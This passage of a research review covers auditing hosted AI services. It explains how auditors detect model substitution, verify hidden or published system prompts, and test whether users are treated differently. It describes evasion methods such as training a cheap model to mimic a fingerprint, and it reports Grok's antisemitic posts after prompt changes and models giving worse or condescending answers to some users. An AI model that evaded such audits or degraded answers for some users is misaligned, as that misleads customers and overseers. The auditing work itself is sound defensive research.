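2. The auditor asks about each fact again under different settings and keeps those with a stable answer, right or wrong.
3. The auditor asks the official endpoint once more and counts how often it disagrees with its own stored answers. This gives an upper limit, p₀, on its normal disagreement rate, with 99% confidence.
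4. The auditor puts the questions to the reseller and counts the disagreements, k, among n usable answers. The reseller fails if P(X ≥ k) is below 5%, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀.

For example, GPT-5.4's stored boiling point for hexamethyldisilazane is 126 °C, and an answer within 3 °C counts as a match. GPT-5.4 had 317 such questions, and its own answers failed to match the stored ones on about five. That puts p₀ at about 4.1%, so a reseller would fail with roughly 20 or more mismatches.

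In tests on 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a genuine model, which leaves open a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. Another 28 checks in September 2026, also without false alarms, lower that limit to about 7%. The method also raised no alarms in 30 checks of genuine models with added role prompts, retrieved documents or different temperatures, while Gao and colleagues' test raised 29 in the same setups.

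Fang and colleagues then audited real resellers. They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, and six of the seven claimed to serve Claude models. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. Five of the low-price versions failed, compared with one of the higher-price versions. This pattern is consistent with cost-cutting, but Fang and colleagues say finding the cause would take independent evidence.

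An audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. Preparing the questions for six flagship models cost a separate $7.07. The method flagged none of nine quantized copies, so it won't help a customer check for quantization. In simulations where a budget model handled only some of the requests, two rounds of questions detected it 95% of the time once its share reached between 15% and 34%, depending on the pair of models.

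*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an even cheaper test, which repeats five simple questions, such as asking the model to pick a number or a color. It uses 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. With some models, however, small configuration changes made the genuine model fail. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish a swapped model from added tools, retrieval or other changes to the service.

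### Tool choices instead of text

Programs that act for a user often ask the model to choose a software tool, and some services return only that choice. *AgentProv* uses these choices as a fingerprint of the model because they depend less on hidden system prompts than the model's wording does.

The auditor writes 20 tasks, each with several tools that would do the job equally well. For an email, the tools might be Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The auditor gives each task to the official endpoint and the reseller's endpoint 50 times each, shuffling the order of the tools, and compares how often each endpoint picks each tool. Suppose the official endpoint picks Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the reseller's endpoint picks them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, for a sum of 0.06. The auditor adds up the sums for all the tasks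 and uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the total.

The method distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never flagged a model compared with itself. The researchers also added three system prompts to each of five models without changing the weights, so any alarm was false. The tool-choice method raised one false alarm in 15 tests (7%), while Gao and colleagues' test raised ten (67%) and Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test raised eight (53%). Gao and colleagues' test flagged three of the five models when the system prompt contained only a single space.

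The researchers compared nine OpenAI models on the gateway OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own API, and all nine passed. An audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar. The test is weak against partial substitution and missed a case in which GPT-4o-mini answered half the requests for GPT-4o.

A reseller could also train a cheap model to imitate the real one's fingerprint, as in the GhostPrint attack that Zhang, Zhang and Qin point to. *AgentProv* tested a similar attack by training a small Qwen model on a larger model's tool choices. The small model passed on the tasks used in training but failed on new ones, which is another reason to keep some tasks private.

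### A secret mark in reasoning summaries

Many reasoning models show users only a short summary of their reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) proposes marking these summaries, which requires the provider to cooperate during setup.

For each model, a trusted auditor draws up a secret list of about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small set of extra weights that make the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts the listed tokens, C, and computes

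Z = (C − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. Suppose genuine summaries of 200 tokens average 110 listed tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. A summary with only 65 scores −4.5, which suggests that another model wrote it.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The main tests used four small open models of up to seven billion parameters. Rewriting the summaries cut average detection on mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained on genuine summaries passed 63% of the time.

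The mark doesn't show which model wrote the answer. A provider could pass the check by having the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

### When the developer updates the model

An official model update can cause an honest reseller to fail an audit. This happens when the auditor's reference predates the update and the reseller passes requests straight to the developer, or when the reference is newer than the update and the reseller still offers the previous snapshot.

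| Fingerprint | What an update requires |
|---|---|
| LLMmap signatures | A new signature for the new version |
| Knowledge-boundary facts | A new check of the official endpoint, and new facts if it disagrees too often with its old answers |
| Tool choices | A new sample from the official endpoint |
| Marked summaries | New calibration and probably new extra weights, with the provider's help |
| Paired reasoning test | No new reference, though the puzzles must still separate high effort from low |

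Fang and colleagues measured how long their stored facts lasted. All 16 models still passed after seven weeks. By week nine, Qwen3.5-397B's disagreement with its own earlier answers had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%. After almost six months, 10 of 11 retested models still passed, but GLM-5's disagreement had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

Some kinds of training change a model's tool choices more than others. In *AgentProv*, models fine-tuned for a chat persona stayed close to their original models. A Qwen3 model trained for reasoning was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models as they were from each other.

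An auditor can avoid outdated references by testing the reseller and the official endpoint on the same day and requesting a dated snapshot where the developer offers one.

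## Published and hidden system prompts

A provider can change a model's answers by rewriting the system prompt, without changing the weights. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reports one model's answers to a question about abortion policy under two system prompts. When the prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant", the model replied that thoughtful people disagree, then listed common ground and points of dispute. The second prompt said that the model belonged to a conservative Christian community and that its faith should shape its answers "in subtle ways" without being mentioned. The model then wrote about protecting "the most vulnerable and defenseless among us" and recommended adoption and support for mothers, without mentioning religion.

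Either answer could pass for the model's ordinary view, so a user who saw only one would have little reason to suspect an instruction. The answer under the plain prompt isn't a neutral baseline, because it includes the claim that most people agree abortion should be "safe, legal, and rare", which many people on both sides would dispute.

Models follow some instructions more reliably than others. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that when text-based AI systems were told to hide that they were AI, every system admitted it less than 1.5% of the time when asked. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts achieve. Some report that stating values explicitly makes unsafe answers rarer, while others find models unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety instructions. A published prompt therefore shows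 what the operator wanted the model to do, which may differ from what the model does.

### What a published prompt can leave out

A model receives much more text than companies usually publish as the system prompt. In chat products, it also gets descriptions of the tools it can use, such as web search. Anthropic leaves these out of its published prompts, and Willison (2026), in *system-prompts*, argues that the descriptions may matter more than the published prompt to people who want to get the most from Claude. He asked Claude to list its tools and got 23, including two for searching the user's past chats. Text from those chats can influence an answer, and so can any notes the service keeps about the user.

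Search results can influence answers too. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, which had no surname, searched the web when users asked for one. The search turned up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the model picked up that name even though it was not in the system prompt.

Software can also add text to individual requests. When a user of OpenAI's programming tool Codex sets a goal, the program adds further instructions at the end of each turn. Anyone can read these instructions because Codex's code is public. Anthropic originally reserved the right to change some requests for Claude Fable 5 in ways that users could not have seen. A company can also publish its chat prompt without revealing any instructions it gives to a safety classifier.

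Finally, a developer can train a behavior into the weights instead of asking for it in the prompt. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic told the model to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". Anthropic dropped the rule from the Opus 4.7 prompt, and Willison presumes the new model no longer needed it. Someone comparing the two prompts might conclude that Anthropic no longer wanted the model to avoid those words.

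### Which companies publish their prompts

Anthropic's *System prompts* is a dated archive of the system prompts for Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, going back to July 2024. These prompts don't apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses in other chats, including all those with search turned on.

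The archive is still useful for tracking policy changes. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, used the published prompts to show that within months Anthropic went from permitting some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic examples. The archive also shows how Anthropic instructs Claude on matters in which it has a stake. In an August 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic addressed the export controls that had forced it to suspend two models. It instructed Claude to confirm the suspension, describe the controls fairly and keep its opinions to itself.

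xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reported that November that xAI regularly released the full text. The repository even included prefixes that xAI adds to requests on its API. In April 2026, however, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems.

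xAI's GitHub page lists the repository as public, with prompts for the chat assistant and the bot on X. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a third-party index, still described the repository a year after xAI created it. Willison's statement is therefore too strong. It would be partly right if the files no longer matched the prompts in the live service, since a repository can stay public after its owner stops updating it.

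The Future of Life Institute found no disclosed system prompts for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt in 2025 to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy, the public therefore could not see the edit in any official text.

Some of these companies are more open about their programming tools. OpenAI's public Codex code includes the instructions for GPT-5.5, among them a rule against mentioning goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. xAI released the code of its tool, Grok Build, and Willison found the system prompts inside. The prompt for its subagents, which handle parts of a larger task, forbids them to reveal it to users, although anyone can read it in the code. So when a model refuses to show its prompt, the user can't conclude that the prompt is secret or contains anything worth hiding.

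### Three Grok incidents in 2025

In February 2025, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok 3's system prompt that included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation," according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. He also said that xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk, who owns the company, was not involved, according to Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. xAI had not yet set up its repository, but it didn't try to stop users from getting the prompt out of the model, and Babuschkin took the episode as evidence that this openness worked.

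In May, users could tell something was wrong with Grok's bot on X without seeing its prompt, because it began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy*, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who made the change and never released the altered prompt. It promised stricter review and said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on "every prompt change", according to the statement quoted by IT-Online.

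Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to its published prompts allowing Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, connected the posts to the new instruction. xAI deleted the line from the repository on July 9.

Three days later, xAI gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said a code update had added old, discarded instructions to the bot's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI had experimented with the prompt to find the lines responsible. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others were instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*,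 Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the first of these lines and did not find it.

Anyone who relied on the repository that week would have blamed an instruction that xAI considered much less important than one it hadn't published. xAI's explanation may be right, but it is based on experiments that outsiders couldn't repeat with the live bot.

Willison noted that xAI copied prompts to the repository by hand and suggested updating it automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt. This would prevent forgotten updates but might not have caught the July fault. xAI said that other code had added the old instructions, so a script that copied only the main prompt file would have missed them. To catch such a fault, xAI would have to publish the complete text that reached the model. Even then, readers would have to trust the company's script, unless hardware could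 attest to the prompt along with the software.

### Asking the model for its prompt

Users often try to get a model to repeat its instructions and compare the result with the published text. This is how the February instruction came to light, and xAI confirmed that the text was real. Without confirmation, extracted text is hard to rely on, because a model may repeat only part of its prompt or generate plausible text that isn't in it. Grok's replies to users in May included the claim that its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" story as real. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, warns that Grok was not a reliable source.

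When asked for its system prompt, a model can also return one it found on the web. In July 2025, an anonymous subscriber reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok that works longer on each answer, would not show its system prompt. Willison first treated this as a step back from transparency, but then saw evidence that the website might have failed to display parts of the text. He also realized that the prompt text users did obtain might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Grok 4 Heavy had found by searching the web.

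If a model could have read the published system prompt online or in training, reciting it exactly is weak evidence that the provider is using it. Unpublished text is more convincing if the model repeats it word for word in several new conversations with web search off, since invented text would usually vary. Even then, the text may be incomplete.

### Counting tokens the user did not send

API providers usually report how many tokens the model received, because they charge for them. With an open model, an auditor can calculate the expected number using the model's tokenizer and the official template that marks where each message begins and ends. If a message should be 30 tokens and the provider reports 55, the model apparently received 25 tokens that the auditor didn't send.

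*AgentProv* applied this check to 75 open-model endpoints on OpenRouter, and 44% reported a different token count than expected. Far fewer had hidden prompts, however. Some endpoints reported too few tokens, and others gave different counts for identical requests. Only nine reported the same surplus every time, and for five of those it was a single token, too short to be much of an instruction.

The largest surplus, 25 tokens on Llama 3.2 3B, may come from Meta's own template. The template for recent Llama models inserts a short block of dates, which the researchers left out of their expected count because some providers omit it. A provider that followed the template exactly would therefore seem to have added text.

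The researchers also ran identity tests on five endpoints with surplus tokens. All five failed Gao and colleagues' text comparison and four passed the tool-choice test, which is consistent with the correct model running with an added prompt. But three of the four endpoints without surplus tokens also failed the text comparison, so this pattern is not a reliable sign of a hidden prompt. A provider could also omit a hidden prompt from its reported token count if it were willing not to charge for it.

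A hidden instruction can also raise a customer's bill by making answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a test that sends each question with and without an added probe and measures how much the answer's length changes. Both requests go through the same system prompt, so the effects of ordinary instructions largely cancel out. The researchers checked this with a general "helpful assistant" prompt and a short safety prompt, neither of which asks for longer answers.

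### Testing for a known prompt

Prompt membership inference tests whether a service's answers match those produced under a known prompt. Levin and colleagues proposed a method called Prompt Detective in their 2025 paper *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, originally to help companies find out whether someone had copied their prompts. Kröger and Barkett describe the procedure:

1. The auditor chooses a set of questions and sends each one several times to the service, and several times to a reference copy of the model that has the known system prompt.
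2. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The auditor averages the embeddings from each source and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, a and b:

   s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is 1 if the averages point in the same direction, and lower the more they diverge. The auditor then runs a permutation test, shuffling the answers to each question between the two sources. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which s is at or below its real value.

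If each embedding had only two numbers and the averages were (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the similarity would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles gave 0.96 or less, the p-value would be 0.012, and the auditor would conclude that the prompts differ. If the p-value were above 0.05, the auditor would report insufficient evidence of a difference, which is a weaker claim than saying the prompts are the same.

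In principle, an auditor could use this method to check Anthropic's archive by giving Claude the published prompt through the API and comparing its answers with those in the Claude app. But the app also gives the model tools and perhaps memories, and it may use one of the unpublished versions of the prompt. Any of these could make an honest provider fail the test. The test is also very sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even typos in a prompt can produce a detectable difference.

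The test can also miss a narrow but important instruction if the auditor doesn't ask about the right subject. Grok's February instruction concerned sources that accused two people of spreading misinformation. An auditor who asked about taxes and schools would probably have seen no effect, however many answers they collected.

### Watching for sudden shifts

Kröger and Barkett adapted the method to monitor a service over time by comparing its answers with its own earlier ones. The auditor doesn't need to know the prompt or have a copy of the model. To test the idea, they wrote pairs of prompts, one neutral and one biased toward a religion or a conspiracy theory. The conspiracy prompts told the model to let the belief influence its answers without stating it. For each topic, they asked the same five general questions throughout, none of which mentioned the particular conspiracy theory. They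 also compared some prompts with themselves to measure false alarms.

| Experiment | Biased prompts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Religious views (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4) | 9 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy theories (same models) | 1 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4's published prompt, edited to favor conservative Christian views | 0 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These are good results for such a simple test, but most of the prompts were only a few sentences long. The Grok experiment used a realistic prompt, but all 37 trials repeated the same edit. Having no false alarms in 13 trials is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The researchers held the model fixed, but on a live service, new weights could set off the same alarm as a new prompt.

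The auditor also has to decide how often to check. xAI's July fault lasted 16 hours, so a weekly check at a random time would have had about a 10% chance of falling within it, and a daily check about 67%. More frequent checks bring more false alarms, so the auditor would need a stricter threshold, as in the hourly logprob survey, or a second test after each alarm.

### The case for secrecy

Neumann, Pi and Singh list legitimate reasons to keep a prompt confidential. Users who can read the safety instructions may find ways around them. Competitors can copy a prompt that took a long time to develop. A published prompt may also help attackers with prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page or file for the model to follow.

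Keeping system prompts secret gives limited protection, because people already extract them and share collections of them. A competitor or attacker can use an extracted prompt even if it is incomplete, but a user can't hold the provider to account without knowing that the text is genuine. The security argument for secrecy is stronger for some details, such as the exact signs of misuse that a safety instruction tells the model to look for. A provider could withhold those lines, mark where they were and publish the rest.

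Anthropic's archive shows that a large company can publish prompts for years and stay competitive. But the archive leaves out tool descriptions and most versions of the prompt, so we can't conclude from it that publishing everything would be safe.

In Neumann and colleagues' survey of 109 people, an overwhelming majority wanted transparency about system prompts. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't resolve the worry about misuse.

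Providers could disclose prompts to a regulator instead of the public. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Disclosing prompts only to a regulator would reduce the risks of misuse and copying, but the regulator would still need a way to check that the reported prompt is the one in use.

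## Detecting different answers for different users

Users can't tell from a published prompt, even an accurate one, whether everyone else gets the same service. Two people can compare their answers, but a difference has several possible causes, most of them innocent.

### Why two users get different answers

| Cause | How it changes the answer | What users are normally told |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The software draws different tokens each time | That answers can vary |
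| Memory and personalization | The service adds the user's name, past chats or preferences to the question | That the feature exists, but not how it affected a given answer |
| Language and location | The model adapts to the question's language or to a location the service supplies | Little |
| Paid tier | The plan determines the models and usage limits | How the plans differ |
| A/B experiment | The provider gives randomly chosen groups different versions | Usually nothing |
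| Account-level safety flag | The service restricts the account or sends its requests to another model | Often a notice |
| Deliberate discrimination | The provider gives some people worse answers on purpose | Nothing |

Providers advertise their paid tiers to get people to upgrade. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites as examples ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and Meta AI's paid bundles, which allow more use of features that need a lot of computing power.

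Random sampling alone can make a pair of answers look discriminatory. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) discuss a request for "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT could take to mean education or engineering. If it picks each meaning half the time regardless of who asks, a woman will get education projects and a man engineering projects in a quarter of cases, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtract the second rate from the first and count only the difference as bias.

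Memory is harder for users to keep track of. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that 96% were saved without an explicit request. OpenAI does state in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. A user's location can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with place. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026), models with the location in their system prompt sometimes mentioned it in such answers.

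According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers send high-risk traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. Vaughan's blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI can reroute all of an account's requests after repeated flags. A notice in the product and the "model" field in the API logs show the rerouting. OpenAI acknowledges that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

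OpenAI also estimates the ages of ChatGPT's users and automatically places anyone it judges to be under 18 in a version with stronger safety protections, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that these users get an email and a prompt to verify their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has misclassified adults, some of whom may have to submit an ID or a selfie video to leave the teen version.

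To find deliberate discrimination, an auditor has to rule out all other causes of a difference in answers, and even then the difference may be an unintended result of training.

### How a paired-account audit works

In a paired-account audit, the auditor creates accounts that differ in one trait and checks whether the service treats them differently.

1. The auditor creates two groups of accounts, A and B. They differ only in the trait under test, such as the name on the profile. They have the same plan, settings, network and type of device.
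2. The auditor sends the same questions from all the accounts at the same time, each in a new chat.
3. The auditor removes names and other clues from the answers and mixes them up, so that whoever scores them doesn't know which group they came from.
4. The auditor computes a score for each account, such as its refusal rate, and then the gap between the two groups' averages.
5. The auditor gets a p-value from a permutation test, shuffling the labels A and B among whole accounts.

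Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used strict matching in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They compared chat products with APIs rather than groups of users, but many of the controls are the same. They turned off memory and chat history, used a fresh browser profile for each trial, and sent all requests from one network. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds to keep model updates from affecting only one side of the comparison.

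Hiding the labels matters even when a model does the scoring. Eloundou and colleagues at first included in their scoring model's input which group had received each answer, and the model classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the labels, it often classified the same pair as a harmful stereotype again. Hiding the labels reduced the problem.

The largest recent audit of this type tested a social network rather than a chatbot. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model controlled each account using one of 14 personas. The researchers randomly divided each persona's 80 accounts between a baseline and versions with a different visible age, gender or location. Because all 80 accounts had the same behavioral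 instructions, the researchers could separate the effect of the visible trait from that of the user's behavior.

Changing the trait mostly had no detectable effect when results were averaged over all personas. Within individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. An auditor who reports only the overall average could therefore miss unequal treatment of particular kinds of user.

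### How many questions and accounts an audit needs

Suppose a service refuses 10% of one group's questions and 15% of the other's. The auditor wants 80% power, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of questions needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

To test whether a provider refuses one group of users more often than another, an auditor needs roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² questions per group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The term in square brackets measures how much refusals vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the gap between the two rates. Telling a 10% refusal rate from 12.5% would take about 2,500 questions per group.

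An auditor who tests many traits will get some false alarms. With 20 independent traits and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. The stricter threshold raises the number of questions needed per group from 680 to about 1,300.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75%, and so on. They then find the last p-value within its limit and report its trait, along with every trait that has a smaller p-value. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to 5% or less.

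All these numbers hold only if each answer is independent evidence. But a provider assigns experiments and safety flags to whole accounts, so a single assignment may affect all of an account's answers. If an A/B test covers half of all users, two accounts will get different versions half the time, whatever their traits. An auditor with one account per group could send thousands of questions and still mistake the experiment for discrimination.

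As a robustness check, Wang, Baumann and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same 200 questions three times from each of three accounts on the same plan. The accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, and a test of all three found no reliable difference (p = 0.08). An auditor who had compared only the first two, treating the roughly 600 answers from each as independent, would have got a p-value of about 0.04 and reported a difference between accounts that the researchers had set up identically.

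Statisticians correct for similarity among answers from the same account by multiplying the required sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per account and ρ measures how similar those answers are. With 68 answers per account and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 4.35, so the auditor needs about 3,000 answers per group instead of 680, or 44 accounts instead of 10.

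Shuffling labels between whole accounts allows for this automatically, but it can't produce a low p-value with only a few accounts. To meet the 0.25% threshold for 20 traits, the auditor needs at least six accounts per group.

### Differences measured in live products

The clearest recent evidence of lower-quality answers comes from Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested the live product through Amazon's app. They used a single account and rewrote ordinary shopping questions as 720 prompts in several English dialects and levels of formality.

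Rufus got 6 of 108 product questions wrong (6%) when they included the verb "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" It got 25 of 36 wrong (69%) when the verb was missing, as is common in African American and Singaporean English, because it searched for other products instead of answering. The difference is too large to be chance, and the cause is specific enough for Amazon to fix. Because the prompts came from software that imitates dialects, Harvey and colleagues describe their results as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who speak it.

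Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, also tested live services, but with real users. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the chat products named Tesla 35% of the time, compared with 93% through the API. Answers to one medical question covered all four options, though the researchers had picked questions because their answers already varied.

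The study shows that users of the same model get much more varied answers than API tests suggest, but it doesn't show that any group got worse answers. It also can't separate personalization from the other differences between a chat product and an API. Those differences can be large even without personal histories. In the 2026 tests by Wang, Baumann and colleagues, which used new accounts with memory off, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average in their chat products than through their APIs. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in ChatGPT than through the API. Auditors therefore have to test ChatGPT itself to learn how it treats its users.

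### Differences measured outside live products

Other studies add information about a user to a model's input, which gives researchers more control but doesn't reproduce what a real account receives. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, OpenAI generated new answers to real ChatGPT users' prompts with different user names, varying the user while keeping the topic fixed. The study found no significant difference in quality between answers for men's and women's names, and harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers. For an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was above 2% on requests to write a story.

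These results are reassuring about names, but outsiders can't repeat the study because the prompts are private. A name also gives a model much less information than a long chat history. The scoring model agreed with human raters less on race than on gender.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found larger effects with fuller descriptions of the user. The researchers tested three models outside any chat product, putting a short biography before each multiple-choice question and varying the person's education, English proficiency and country. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Some refusals were condescending or imitated broken English.

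GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, but it answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately for less educated users. All three models are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect. The study shows that a model can answer differently depending on a user's background, but it doesn't measure how often today's services do this.

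CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) measures how adding phrases such as "based in Tibet" to the system prompt affects the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase and 27.2% of the time for an industrial control system in Tibet. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. These results aren't evidence that DeepSeek gives some customers worse code, because the security company ran the model's open weights directly rather than testing DeepSeek's app or API, and it varied the topic rather than the user's account.

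The Tibet figure is weak evidence because the gap could be due to chance. CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations with 250 answers each. If we treat the answers as independent, a gap this large has a p-value of about 0.03, so we would expect three or four of the 120 comparisons with the baseline to show a similar gap by chance. The refusals are much harder to explain as chance, since Western models almost always wrote the code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that the insecure code may be a side effect of political training. A customer who mentioned Tibet could get worse code whether or not DeepSeek intended it, but only if the live service behaves like the raw weights.

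### What test accounts miss

New accounts have no real history, so an auditor can't use them to test how months of memories change a user's answers. The auditor can invent a history, but it may not be realistic. In Wang, Ho and Koyejo's study, simulated user profiles tended to produce even more varied recommendations than real users got.

Heavy testing can also change how a service treats the test accounts. OpenAI says its extra safety checks can depend on an account's recent activity, so an auditor who sends many questions about hacking may end up measuring the effects of flags those questions triggered. The auditor should send the questions in a different random order on each pair of accounts and record every notice from the service.

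Terms of service may forbid automated use or fake accounts, which Wang, Baumann and colleagues warn could stop others from repeating their work. Morosini and colleagues relied on a US court decision about research that breaks a platform's terms, and worked with a law clinic. Few auditors can get that kind of help, and clear legal protection would make such studies easier to repeat.

Even a large audit can't rule out that a provider treats one particular person differently. If the provider singles out one user in 10,000, an auditor with 100 randomly chosen accounts has a 1% chance of including a target. New test accounts may have no chance of being targeted, because the provider is targeting a real person. A transparency log, a public record that everyone can check, could make it harder for a provider to give one person different software unnoticed.

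Someone who suspects that a provider gives them worse answers than it gives other users can ask 19 other people to send the same questions. If the 20 accounts were interchangeable, that person's account would have a 5% chance of getting the worst score. But the accounts have different chat histories, which may explain a bad score better than the person's identity does.

### Data donated by real users

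Researchers can also ask real users for their chat histories. European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can then share. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT conversations and, optionally, other data through a website that explained how to request the data and the risks. Dash and colleagues' 80 users come from the same collection.

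Records donated by users can show things that test accounts can't, such as which memories ChatGPT saved and which model it recorded for each conversation, though the provider writes these records itself. Donors also ask different questions, so it's hard to tell whether one donor got worse answers than another.

The privacy risk is high. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of the memories contained personal data and 52% contained psychological details, such as a fear of failure. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analyzed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health information in about 21% of them. Software had already replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels, but a combination of symptoms, job and age may still identify someone. The researchers used an open model offline to avoid sending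 the conversations to another AI company.

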